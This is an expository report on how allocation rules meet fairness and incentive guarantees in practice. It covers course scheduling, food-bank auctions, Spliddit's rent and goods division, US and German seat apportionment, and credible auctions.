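| School | No limits | Original envy limit | "Contested" envy limit | Harvard's draft |
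|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school | 1 | 0 | 1 | 66 |
| Ivy League school | 21 | 15 | 1 | 107 |
| Third school | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

Under the original envy limit, no student may prefer the schedule of anyone whose random starting budget was smaller. This guarantees that the rule is strategyproof in the large. Yet at the Ivy League school the search found 15 profitable lies, which improved students' schedules by 8.5 per cent on average. Without exact information about the other students' preferences, it still found 11, with an average gain of 4.7 per cent.

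The researchers had expected the rule to be safe in practice, and in over a year of work they had not predicted this problem. In a simplified example, Rosa and Sam both want the last seat in a popular computing course, and Rosa started with the larger budget. Rosa wants a research project with her supervisor even more, and the project has unlimited places and costs nothing. Sam's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

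If Sam misses the computing course, he can afford economics and will overfill it. The computer avoids this by adjusting the budgets so that Sam gets computing. Rosa gets only her project, which she prefers to Sam's schedule of just the computing course. She therefore does not envy him by the original definition, so the limit does not protect her.

Now suppose Rosa falsely reports that she prefers computing to the project. Giving Sam the computing seat would make her appear to envy him, so the limit forbids it. This improves her chance of getting the computing course, and she still gets the project because it has places for everyone. The lie can only help her. The rule's designers added the limit to prevent manipulation, but in this case it made manipulation possible.

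Their repair changes what counts as envy. Rosa can now compare her schedule with any she could build from Sam's courses and the free ones, meaning those with a price of zero. She would prefer computing and the project together to the project alone, so her complaint now counts even when she is honest. In symbols, if student i started with a larger budget than student j, she must like her own schedule at least as much as every schedule contained in aⱼ ∪ F, where aⱼ is j's schedule and F is the set of free courses. With this constraint, the search found only one profitable lie at the Ivy League school, with a gain of 0.02 per cent.

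The large-market guarantee was misleading here because it had led the researchers to expect that students at a real school would not gain by lying. But it did reflect a real difference between this mechanism and Harvard's draft. Even at the Ivy League school, the search found about seven times as many lies that helped students under the draft as under the original envy limit.

The test covers only three schools and fairly simple lies. Real students might think of more complicated ones, but they would also have less information than the program did. The researchers could not explain why only one school was vulnerable, although that school had two courses so popular that their prices exceeded some students' budgets. They also could not test the original version of A-CEEI, which adjusts budgets only at random, because it was still too slow. A variant of the new program is now in commercial use.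 Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells it, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Envy-freeness at Munich

Many universities still register students first-come, first-served, which works much like a serial dictatorship in which speed, rather than a lottery, sets the order. The informatics department at the Technical University of Munich replaced such a system for large introductory classes. Students needed a small teaching group in each of up to four subjects, and they cared about the whole week's timetable because a bad combination could mean long gaps or extra journeys.

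Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018) describe its replacement, bundled probabilistic serial, in *Assigning Course Schedules*. The rule first gives each student probabilities of receiving different timetables, then holds a lottery that matches those probabilities. It guarantees that no student would prefer another's probabilities to her own. It is only weakly strategyproof. A student may raise her chance of one timetable by misreporting, but no lie can give her a set of probabilities that is better by every standard. The lottery may also overfill a group, by at most three seats when timetables have four groups.

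Students stated their preferred days, times and breaks, and a computer used these to rank possible timetables. Students could then adjust the ranking. The department used the rule for 1,439 students in the summer of 2017 and 1,778 the following winter. Bichler and colleagues compared the results with simulations of first-come, first-served registration using the same preferences. The new rule placed slightly more students and gave them timetables they ranked slightly higher. The larger difference was in envy, which was substantial under first-come, first-served and absent under the new rule. The department then adopted the new rule permanently, accepting weaker protection against lying in return for stronger protection against envy.

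### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America, a charity that supplies about 200 food banks across the United States, went further and adopted an auction that bidders can clearly manipulate. Until 2005, it offered loads of donated food to food banks in turn, with priority based on need. The charity knew roughly how much food each one needed but not what kind, so it could offer potatoes to a food bank that already had plenty.

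Food bank directors and University of Chicago economists, including Canice Prendergast, designed the new system. Each food bank receives an artificial currency, called shares, according to the need in its area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder for each load wins it and pays what it bid. Each night the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. Food banks can save shares, and small ones can borrow them or bid jointly for a load.

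This auction is not strategyproof, because a food bank that bids a load's full value gains nothing by winning it. It should bid less, and how much less depends on what it expects others to bid. But the auction avoids the mistake Budish found in the university auctions. A student's points become worthless when she graduates, whereas a food bank that loses today can use its shares tomorrow. Budish noted that artificial money would work like real money if people could always spend it later.

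Prendergast (2022) measured the results in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. Food banks chose very different food from what they had received before. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, and more of the food came from nearby. He estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or about $115 million a year. This estimate compares the new system with the old queue, so it does not measure how much value was lost to strategic bidding. The gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, which they could not do in the queue.

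## Envy-freeness in dividing goods and rent

Like Munich's informatics department, the designers of Spliddit, a free website that helps people divide things, cared more about preventing envy than about preventing users from lying about their preferences. Ariel Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman launched the site from Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, and it promised users "provably fair solutions". *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) reports more than 100,000 users and 35,000 real cases in its first two and a half years, over 25,000 of them about rent. Spliddit explains what each rule guarantees but not how the rule works, so its record shows whether people who know the guarantee also find the results fair.

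### The first rule for goods

*Spliddit* (Goldman and Procaccia, 2014) describes the site's first rule for dividing goods, such as the contents of a dead parent's house. Each person divides 1,000 points among the goods, and the rule assumes that a bundle is worth the total points that person gave its goods. The rule then goes through three levels of fairness, from strongest to weakest.

1. Envy-freeness: no one gives another person's bundle more points than their own.
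2. Proportionality: each of n people gets a bundle that they value at 1,000/n points or more.
3. The maximin share: each person gets at least as much as they could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and letting everyone else choose first. In symbols, person i's maximin share is the largest value of minⱼ vᵢ(Xⱼ) over all ways of dividing the goods into bundles X₁, …, Xₙ, where vᵢ is i's points.

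The rule takes the highest level that is possible and, among the divisions that meet it, picks one with the highest total points.

Even giving everyone their maximin share can be impossible with three or more people, but the counterexamples are elaborate. *Indivisible Goods* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026) presents one in which someone has to fall short by one point in about four million. For such cases, Spliddit could still guarantee everyone at least two-thirds of their maximin share, and later work has raised that to three-quarters.

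### Five goods and three people

In January 2016 a user wrote to the site that he and his three brothers had to divide more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture. He had tried the demo with three people and five goods, and had each person put 200 points on every good. He asked why the rule gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others.

Five goods cannot be divided equally among three people, so envy-freeness was impossible. Proportionality was also impossible, because it requires 333⅓ points each. At 200 points per good, each person would need two goods, or six in all. The maximin share guarantee could still be met. However a person divides five goods into three bundles, one bundle has at most one good, so everyone's maximin share is 200 points. The 3–1–1 split gives everyone at least that. It also has the highest possible total, because any division that hands out all five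 goods adds up to 1,000 points.

A 2–2–1 split passes the same tests, but the rule did not favor it. The maximin share guarantee held as proved but was misleading in this case, because the designers had relied on it to make results fair when stronger levels of fairness were impossible. This result persuaded them that they needed a different rule.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In May 2016 Spliddit replaced the rule with maximum Nash welfare. The new rule multiplies the points each person gives their own bundle and picks the division with the largest product.

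| Division | Each person's points | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1–1 | 600, 200, 200 | 1,000 | 24 million |
| 2–2–1 | 400, 400, 200 | 1,000 | 32 million |
| 3–2–0 | 600, 400, 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The new rule therefore chooses 2–2–1. This split is also envy-free up to one good (EF1), because the person with one good would not envy a two-good bundle if one good were removed from it. The 3–1–1 split is not EF1, because removing one good from the largest bundle still leaves two.

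*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proves that the rule is always both EF1 and Pareto efficient when bundles are worth the sum of their goods. The rule is efficient because any change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the product it maximizes. To prove EF1, suppose person i would still envy person j no matter which single good were removed from j's bundle. Write Aᵢ and Aⱼ for their bundles, and let g be the good in Aⱼ with the lowest ratio of j's points to i's.

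1. Since g has the lowest ratio, vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) ≤ vⱼ(Aⱼ)/vᵢ(Aⱼ).
2. Since i would envy j even without g, vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) < vᵢ(Aⱼ).
3. Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives [vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)] × [vⱼ(Aⱼ) − vⱼ(g)] > vᵢ(Aᵢ) × vⱼ(Aⱼ).

Moving g from j to i would thus raise the product, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as large as possible. A separate argument covers cases where someone must end up with nothing. Simpler rules guarantee either EF1 or efficiency, but not both. Taking turns guarantees EF1, and maximising total points guarantees efficiency.

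Caragiannis and colleagues also ran the new rule on 1,281 real cases from the site, with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. In more than 95 per cent of them, everyone got their full maximin share, and no one in any case got less than three-quarters of it. The theorem guarantees much less. With three people, for example, it guarantees each person half of their maximin share.

It is less clear how much the EF1 theorem itself mattered. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) tested an alternative called leximin, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Leximin does not guarantee EF1, but it produced an efficient EF1 division in 913 of 914 real Spliddit cases. Its divisions were completely envy-free in 55 per cent of the cases, compared with 46 per cent for maximum Nash welfare. Leximin also gives 2–2–1 in the case from the email. The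 proof of EF1 was a large part of the designers' argument for maximum Nash welfare, but leximin would almost always have given users EF1 too.

EF1 also allows some bad results, even when combined with efficiency. Suppose one heir values a ring and a watch equally, and the other wants only the watch. Giving both to the first heir is efficient, and it is EF1 because the second heir would not envy the first if the watch were removed from the first heir's share, but it leaves the second heir with nothing. Maximum Nash welfare gives her the watch. Caragiannis and colleagues recommend it partly because its results look fair in cases like this, where EF1 and efficiency alone would allow something worse.

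People may also be dissatisfied with a division that is free of envy only if they imagine a good removed. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) notes that each pair of people may have to imagine removing a different good, so the imagined removals could together cover every good. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites experimental evidence that people are generally more satisfied when a division avoids envy by withholding some information about who got what.

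### Many envy-free rents

Money makes full envy-freeness possible, because a low enough rent can make up for a bad room. In Spliddit's rent tool, each housemate divides the total rent among the rooms according to what each room is worth to them. A housemate's gain is the value of their room minus its price, and a split is envy-free if no one would gain more from another room at that room's price. An envy-free split always exists and is always Pareto efficient.

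A flat's rent can usually be split in infinitely many envy-free ways. Suppose Pia and Raj share a flat that costs $2,000 a month. Pia values the large room at $1,400 and the small one at $600, while Raj values each at $1,000. Pia gets the large room, and any price for it from $1,000 to $1,400 is envy-free.

| Large room | Small room | Pia's gain | Raj's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $0 |
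| $1,200 | $800 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,400 | $600 | $0 | $400 |

Gal, Mash and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* Three people rent three rooms for $3 in total, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One person could pay the whole $3 while the others live free. The one who pays envies no one, because the free rooms are worthless to her, but few people would call this fair.

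Spliddit's first rent rule found an envy-free split, but not necessarily a good one. Since April 2015 the site has used the maximin rule, which picks the envy-free split that maximizes the smallest gain any tenant gets. (The maximin share is a different idea.) A computer first finds the assignment of rooms with the highest total value, then solves for the prices. The rule charges $1,200 for Pia's room in one example and $1 for each of the three rooms in the other.

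Gal and colleagues prove that the maximin split also makes the gap between the largest and smallest gains as narrow as envy-freeness allows. But an envy-free split with the narrowest gap is not always the maximin split. In one real case, two envy-free splits both had a gap of $364, but the smallest gain was about $414 in one and $292 in the other. In real cases with two to four housemates, compared with an arbitrary envy-free split, the maximin rule narrowed the gap by an average of 9 per cent of the total rent and raised the smallest gain by 4 per cent of the rent.

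### What users thought

To find out whether users cared about the difference, Gal and colleagues emailed 344 people who had used the rent tool in 2015, and 46 took part for $10 each. Each saw two envy-free splits of their own flat, in random order. The room assignment was the same in both, but one split used maximin prices and the other used arbitrary envy-free prices. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the housemates' names and altered their values by up to 15 per cent. Participants rated each split from 1 to 5.

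| Average rating | Arbitrary envy-free prices | Maximin prices |
|---|---|---|
| Own room and rent | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness to the others | 2.82 | 4.15 |

In one flat, the arbitrary prices gave the three housemates gains of $21, $186 and $825, while the maximin prices gave each $344. The housemate who gained $21 wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying." Maximin prices cannot lower everyone's rent, because the total is fixed. Gal and colleagues think participants liked the maximin prices mainly because the gains were more equal.

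The sample is small, and only 13 per cent of those invited took part. But the participants were judging their own homes, whereas laboratory subjects divide goods that only stand in for money. The result is good evidence that envy-freeness is not enough, but it cannot show whether people need envy-freeness at all, because both splits were envy-free. Earlier bargaining experiments, reviewed in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, suggest that people care more about reducing inequality and about efficiency than about avoiding envy.

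### Gaming the rules

Both of Spliddit's current rules reward some false reports. With two housemates, the maximin price of the large room is the average of their values for it. If Pia claims to value it at $1,100, the price falls from $1,200 to $1,050. She still gets the room, and her true gain rises from $200 to $350, while Raj's falls to $50. But if she claims only $900, Raj gets the large room, and she pays $1,050 for the small one, which she values at $600.

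Maximum Nash welfare has a similar weakness. Suppose Tara and Will are dividing a piano, a clock and a desk.

| Heir | Piano | Clock | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tara | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Will | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If both are honest, Tara gets the piano and Will gets the rest, for a product of 500 × 1,000. If Tara instead reports 100 for the piano, 800 for the clock and 100 for the third item, the piano alone no longer seems enough for her. The largest product is now 900 × 500, which gives her the piano and the clock. By her true values, her share rises from 500 points to 800, while Will's falls from 1,000 to 500.

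No redesign can prevent manipulation without giving up another property. For goods, a rule that is both strategyproof and efficient must be a dictatorship, as with course schedules. For rent, no rule is both envy-free and strategyproof. Spliddit's designers accepted manipulation, reasoning that users enter their values privately and mostly do not know how the rules work. Shah adds that a housemate who does not know the others' values has a reason to be honest, since only honest reports ensure that she will not envy anyone.

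These are arguments about how people probably behave, and nobody has tested them against users' true values. They are more convincing for new housemates than for heirs. Tara's lie works because she knows that Will does not want the piano, and a sister might well know that. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) describes research on incentives in rent division as fairly limited. The designers ignored strategyproofness, in this report's sense of the word, though they knew about it and gave their reasons.

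### When people are unsure what a room is worth

Honest housemates may also misjudge what each room is worth to them, especially if they have seen the flat only once. In *Robust Rent Division*, Peters, Procaccia and Zhu show that even small errors can create envy. In their example, three people share a rent of $1,000, and the rooms go to Alice, Bob and Charlie in that order.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
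|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's value | $300 | $400 | $300 |
| Bob's value | $300 | $700 | $0 |
| Charlie's value | $300 | $100 | $600 |
| Maximin price | $100 | $500 | $400 |
| Robust price | $200 | $450 | $350 |

At the maximin prices, Bob gains $200 from his own room and would gain the same from Alice's. If he moves in, finds a fault and lowers his value for his room to $600, he envies her. At the robust prices, everyone prefers their own room by at least $150, so Bob still does not envy Alice after finding the fault. Peters and colleagues call the rule that sets the robust prices lexislack. It maximizes the smallest margin by which anyone prefers their own room, then the next smallest, and so on.

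They added random errors to the values in 1,000 real Spliddit cases, and the maximin prices led to envy significantly more often than the robust ones. An independent online tool, *Robust Rental Harmony*, had already criticised Spliddit's prices for lying "on the boundary of envy". But robust prices can make the gains less equal. All three housemates gain $200 at the maximin prices, whereas at the robust prices Alice gains $100 and the others $250 each. Gal and colleagues' participants disliked unequal gains, but no one has asked users whether they would rather have unequal gains or a greater risk of envy.

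The model can also assign a tenant a room that she values highly but cannot afford, because it treats a dollar of rent as equally costly to everyone. *Expressive mechanisms for equitable rent division on a budget* (2019) and *Fair Rent Division* (2025) extend envy-free pricing to tenants with budget limits.

### The site and its rules now

Spliddit stopped working in 2022. Procaccia reports on his home page that Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian have since restored it, with a much better rule for dividing chores. Acharya and de Raaij's lecture notes from spring 2026 still list maximum Nash welfare as Spliddit's rule for goods.

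Researchers have also looked for guarantees stronger than EF1, and several results in 2026 showed how little can be guaranteed beyond it. Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) requires that any envy disappear when the good the envious person values least is removed from the envied bundle. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a case with three people and eight goods where no division is EFX, but in that case a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its goods. When values add up, as on Spliddit, an EFX division always exists for up to three people, and the question is open for four or more.

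Caragiannis and colleagues had proposed another guarantee, the pairwise maximin share, which applies the maximin share to each pair of people and the goods they hold between them. Maximum Nash welfare met it in more than 90 per cent of the 1,281 real cases. *PMMS Allocations Need Not Exist for 3 Agents with Additive Valuations* (2026) proves that no rule can always meet it, even with three people and nine goods. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives a case with four people and eight goods, all of which everyone values, where no division is both EFX and Pareto efficient. Even if EFX divisions always exist, a website that promised them would sometimes have to reject a division that was better for some users and worse for none.

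## Monotonicity in dividing seats among states and parties

Seats in a legislature cannot be split into fractions. Every state wants as many seats as it can get, so officials don't need to ask about preferences. They use a formula based on populations or votes. The properties that have caused the most trouble concern what happens when those numbers change.

Suppose a country has P people, pᵢ of them in state i, and a house of h seats. State i's exact proportional share, called its quota, is qᵢ = h × pᵢ/P. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) gives New York's quota after the 2020 census as 26.56 seats.

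- Quota property: every state gets its quota rounded either down or up, so New York must get 26 or 27 seats.
- House monotonicity: if the house grows and populations stay the same, no state loses a seat.
- Population monotonicity: no state loses a seat while another that has grown no faster gains one. In symbols, if p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ, then i cannot lose seats while j gains them. This applies even when the size of the house changes, so it implies house monotonicity.

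### Largest remainders and the Alabama paradox

Alexander Hamilton's method, which Congress approved in 1792 and President Washington vetoed, always satisfies the quota property.

1. Each state gets its quota rounded down.
2. The seats left over go, one each, to the states with the largest remainders, which are the fractions dropped in step 1.

Thomas Jefferson's method won instead. Peyton Young, who wrote a history of the subject with Michel Balinski, says it won largely because it gave Virginia an extra seat. Congress adopted Hamilton's method in 1850 and used it on and off until 1900.

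An example from Dominik Peters (2025) shows what can go wrong.

| State | Population | Quota, 10 seats | Seats | Quota, 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 145 | 1.450 | 2 | 1.595 | 1 |
| Middle | 340 | 3.400 | 3 | 3.740 | 4 |
| Large | 515 | 5.150 | 5 | 5.665 | 6 |

In a house of ten, rounding every quota down fills nine seats, and the small state gets the tenth because it has the largest remainder. An eleventh seat raises every quota by 10 per cent, which adds 0.145 to the small state's remainder but 0.34 and 0.515 to those of the two larger states. Rounding down still fills nine seats, and the two larger states now take both of the remaining seats.

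C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, found the same effect in real figures after the 1880 census, when he calculated the seat allocation for every House size from 275 to 350. With 299 seats, Alabama's quota was 7.646. Futility Closet's *Apportionment Paradoxes* (2013) explains that Alabama got an eighth seat because its remainder was larger than those of Texas and Illinois. Adding a 300th seat raised every state's quota by about 0.33%, which was roughly 0.026 for Alabama, 0.03 for Texas and 0.06 for Illinois, and left Texas and Illinois with larger remainders than Alabama. Macmillan's *The Hamilton Method* reports that Texas went from 9 seats to 10, Illinois from 18 to 19, and Alabama from 8 to 7.

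Congress did not drop the method at once. According to Ariel Procaccia, it chose a house of 325, a size at which Hamilton's method agreed with Daniel Webster's. After the 1900 census the paradox returned, affecting Colorado and Maine. The chairman of the House census committee, who had political reasons to dislike Colorado, noticed that the state would get three seats at every house size from 350 to 400 except 357, which would give it two. Congress then replaced Hamilton's method with Webster's, and Young gives the Alabama paradox as the reason. House monotonicity was therefore decisive, partly because of partisan interest. As long as the method lacked this property, a majority could look for a house size at which its opponents lost a seat.

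Hamilton's method also breaks population monotonicity, a failure mathematicians call the population paradox. In the year after the 1900 census, Virginia's population grew by 1.07 per cent and Maine's by 0.67 per cent, yet Gölz and colleagues report that the method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. When the rest of the country grows faster than both states, both quotas shrink, and the larger state's quota can shrink by more even though that state grew faster than the smaller one.

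### Divisor methods and the switch of 1941

Jefferson's and Webster's methods belong to a family called divisor methods, which avoid both paradoxes.

1. Choose a divisor, such as 500,000 people per seat, and divide each state's population by it.
2. Round each result up or down at a fixed threshold.
3. If this gives out too few seats, lower the divisor and start again. If it gives out too many, raise it.

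The methods differ only in the threshold between a seats and a + 1.

| Method | Threshold | Between 1 and 2 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | a + 1 (always round down) | 2 |
| Webster | a + ½ | 1.5 |
| Hill | √(a(a + 1)) | 1.414 |
| Dean | a(a + 1)/(a + ½) | 1.333 |
| Adams | a (always round up) | 1 |

A larger house needs a lower divisor, which can only raise each state's result, so no state loses a seat. In Peters's example, Webster's method gives the three states 1, 4 and 5 seats in a house of ten, and 2, 4 and 5 in a house of eleven. Population monotonicity holds because the order in which two states receive their next seats depends only on their own populations and current seats. State i comes before state j when pᵢ/d(aᵢ) is larger than pⱼ/d(aⱼ), where d(a) is the threshold, and population growth in other states cannot reverse that order.

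Congress replaced Webster's method with Hill's in 1941, and Hill's is still the law. Young points out that the switch moved a seat from Michigan to Arkansas, which practically guaranteed the Democratic majority one more seat. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, attributes the choice partly to Hill's method avoiding the paradoxes, but that cannot explain the switch because Webster's avoids them too.

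The Democrats also had scientific support. A National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended Hill's method as neutral between large and small states because it was the middle one of the five methods. Young tested this reasoning on 22 censuses and found that Hill's method favours small states by 3 to 4 per cent, while Webster's is close to unbiased. Both methods are monotone, so Congress could not use monotonicity to choose between them, and it adopted the one that helped the majority.

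### Balinski and Young's theorem

Divisor methods do not always satisfy the quota property. In *The Theory of Apportionment*, Balinski and Young (1980) prove that divisor methods are the only population monotone methods under a few basic conditions, such as ignoring states' names. They also prove that no population monotone method always satisfies the quota property if there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states.

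Their proof works by comparing two censuses. Here it is with seven seats and a total population of 4,200 in both.

| State | First population | Quota | Second population | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3,006 | 5.010 | 2,394 | 3.990 |
| X | 400 | 0.667 | 1,197 | 1.995 |
| Y | 400 | 0.667 | 303 | 0.505 |
| Z | 394 | 0.657 | 306 | 0.510 |

1. In the first census, the quota property gives W at least five seats. At most two are left for X, Y and Z, so one of these states gets nothing. That must be Z, the smallest.
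2. In the second census, W can have at most four seats and X at most two. At least one is left for Y and Z, and Z must get it because it is now larger than Y.
3. W has lost a seat and Z has gained one. But W's population fell by 20 per cent and Z's by 22 per cent, so population monotonicity forbids this.

This proof assumes that a larger state never gets fewer seats than a smaller one. Gölz and colleagues proved the result for five states without that assumption. Varshney did the same for four states, allowing comparisons between houses of different sizes. With three states, Webster's method has both properties.

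House monotonicity alone is compatible with the quota property. Balinski and Young designed a method that gives out seats one at a time, in the order Jefferson's method would, but skips any state whose next seat would put it above its quota rounded up. They advise against it because it is badly prone to the population paradox.

### How often the quota property fails

Congress gave up the guarantee of the quota property when it dropped Hamilton's method, but *Apportionment and rounding schemes* reports that neither Webster's method nor Hill's has ever violated that property on American data. It also cites simulations by Balinski and Young in which Webster's method would violate it about once in 1,600 apportionments, or once in 16,000 years. Jefferson's method does much worse. After the 2000 census, it would have given California 55 seats on a quota of 52.45.

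Quota failures can be more common if every state is guaranteed a seat, as in the United States. Suppose three states have quotas of 0.02, 3.95 and 6.03 in a house of ten. Webster's and Hill's methods both give the smallest state its guaranteed seat, the middle state four seats and the largest state five, although the largest state's quota is above six. Wunder and Cutrone (2026), in *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, calculate that with three states, the probability of a failure under either method approaches 19 per cent as the house grows. Their model allows the smallest state to be tiny compared with the others, whereas no American state had a quota below one half in 1970.

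Balinski and Young also argue that a failure of the quota property would do little harm. Moving a seat from a small state to bring a large one up to its quota would take far more representation per head from the small state's residents than it would give the large state's. Legislators could reasonably ignore the quota property because its failures remained theoretical under the methods that replaced Hamilton's, whereas they had seen monotonicity fail repeatedly.

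States still fight over single seats, but now they dispute the census. New York would have kept its 27th seat in 2020 with 89 more residents, and similar near misses led Massachusetts and Utah to sue after earlier censuses. Gölz and colleagues propose a lottery in which each state's expected number of seats equals its quota, so a small counting error would barely change that number. Every outcome of their lottery satisfies the quota property and house monotonicity, but not population monotonicity.

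### How votes cost a German party a seat

Germany began using Hamilton's method to divide seats among parties in 1987. The Bundestag, its parliament, often gained extra seats after an election, so the Alabama paradox could realistically occur. Pehle (2008) reports in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009* that parliament switched to Webster's method in March 2008 to avoid the paradox, about nine years after the federal returning officer recommended the change. The two largest parliamentary groups proposed the switch together, which makes a partisan motive less likely than in 1941.

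That reform did not fix a more serious failure. Germans cast a first vote for a local candidate and a second for a party's list in their state. Seats were allocated in three steps.

1. Second votes across the country determined how many seats each party was due.
2. Each party divided its seats among its state lists in proportion to their second votes.
3. A party that had won more constituencies in a state than its share there kept them all. The additional ones were called overhang seats.

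Suppose, using invented figures, that a party is due 180 seats nationally and wins 13 constituencies in Saxony. Now suppose it had received more second votes there, but not enough to change its national seat total.

| | Fewer Saxon votes | More Saxon votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seats due in Saxony | 10 | 11 |
| Seats held in Saxony | 13 | 13 |
| Seats held elsewhere | 170 | 169 |
| Total held | 183 | 182 |

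The extra votes move one of the party's seats from another state to Saxony. The party gains nothing in Saxony, where it already holds 13 seats, so it loses one seat overall. Germans call this negative vote weight.

Usually no one could see this in advance. But in 2005 a candidate's death delayed the vote in one Dresden constituency until after the results from the rest of the country were out. The centre-right CDU already had three overhang seats in Saxony, and it could work out that it would lose a seat if it won more than 41,225 second votes in Dresden. Its supporters were better off giving it only their first vote, and Pehle reports that they received advice to do so.

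The Constitutional Court had already heard about the problem in a case it decided in 1997, in which the lawyer Hans Meyer showed that the CDU would have won two more seats in 1994 with 45,000 fewer second votes in Saxony and Thuringia. The judges split evenly on overhang seats, and neither side addressed his point. Pehle credits Dresden with making the effect clear to the wider public.

In July 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled the effect unconstitutional. Its press release of 3 July gives two main reasons. A vote must be able to help the party it is cast for, and voters must be able to tell whether they are helping or harming that party. The court also found that the effect was not a rare exception. In Hamburg, the Social Democrats could have claimed one more seat with about 19,500 fewer second votes. Like India's Supreme Court when it ruled out justified envy, the German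 court made an axiom a legal requirement. It gave parliament until June 2011 to comply.

### Three attempts at a remedy

In 2011 the governing parties passed a new law against the opposition's votes, according to Democracy International. The law made each state's number of seats depend on turnout, which brought the problem back in another form. *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011), by Mehr Demokratie, a campaign group that challenged the law, recalculated the Dresden vote as if 5,000 CDU supporters had stayed at home. Saxony would have had 33 seats instead of 34, and the CDU would have been due 10 of them instead of 11. But the party would have kept its Saxon constituencies anyway, so it would have lost no seats there. The court struck down the law's core provisions in July 2012, as *Germany's Mixed-Member Electoral System* (2012) describes, so the government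 could not keep a remedy that broke the axiom.

From 2013, the law first divided seats among the states by population and later added seats to compensate other parties for overhang seats. This enlarged the Bundestag from its normal 598 members to 709 after the 2017 election and more than 730 after the 2021 election. Wikipedia's *Results of the 2021 German federal election* explains that some of the seats were added to avoid negative vote weight.

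A centre-left coalition fixed the number of Bundestag seats at 630 in 2023 and abolished overhang seats. A constituency winner now gets a seat only if the party's second votes in that state cover it. The party's total depends on its national second votes, so extra votes in one state can no longer reduce that total.

The same law also abolished a clause that let a party with under 5 per cent of the national vote enter parliament if it won three constituencies. This threatened the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party. Aussiedlerbote's *What You Need to Know About the New Right to Vote* reports that the court unanimously upheld the core of the reform but ruled that abolishing the clause was unconstitutional.

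The new rule first applied in February 2025. The returning officer's provisional list of constituency winners without a seat, *Übersicht der Wahlkreise, deren Wahlkreisbewerber mit Erststimmenmehrheit im Verfahren der Zweitstimmendeckung keinen Sitz erhalten* (Die Bundeswahlleiterin, 2025), includes candidates from the CDU, CSU, Social Democrats and far-right AfD. Five were CDU candidates in Hesse. A parliament of fixed size cannot always seat every constituency winner and keep the parties proportional, so some winners could not be seated once Germany stopped adding seats.

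## Sellers, owners and hospitals that the proofs left out

Hamilton's method takes the size of the House as given, but Congress chose that size, and a committee chairman could look for one at which Colorado lost a seat. Many guarantees leave out someone in a similar position. A proof that a rule is strategyproof covers the people whose reports the model describes, but it doesn't rule out manipulation by the person who runs the rule, a firm that owns several participants, or an institution that decides which participants to enter.

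### The seller who sees the bids

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Lena. If the best rival bid is $60, she wins by bidding $100 and pays $60. Any other winning bid would get her the same price, and a bid below $60 would lose her the painting. If the best rival bid is $120, she could win only by bidding higher and paying $120, more than the painting is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins, so she can do no better than to bid $100, whatever the others do.

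Now suppose that only the seller sees the bids. Lena has bid $100 and should pay $60, but the seller tells her that someone else bid $99 and collects an extra $39. She can't disprove the claim, because an honest auction with a rival bid of $99 would look the same to her.

Sellers do this in practice. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. It also quotes a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

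If Lena expects the seller always to charge her just under her own bid, she gains almost nothing by bidding an honest $100. She should instead bid less than the item is worth to her, as food banks do in Feeding America's auction. The theorem's guarantee that bidders do best by bidding honestly therefore doesn't hold when the seller can lie.

### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li model a seller who talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. They call a departure from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rivals. An auction is "credible" if the seller cannot expect to gain from any safe departure.

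Their main result concerns optimal auctions, which earn the seller the highest expected revenue possible when bidders are free to stay out and act in their own interest. It assumes that there is one item, only the winner pays, and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which meets a technical condition called regularity. Under these assumptions, no optimal auction is at once static, strategyproof and credible. Static means that each bidder acts exactly once, knowing nothing about what the others have done. An optimal auction can have any two of these properties, and each pair determines one familiar format.

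| Optimal auction | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays her own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

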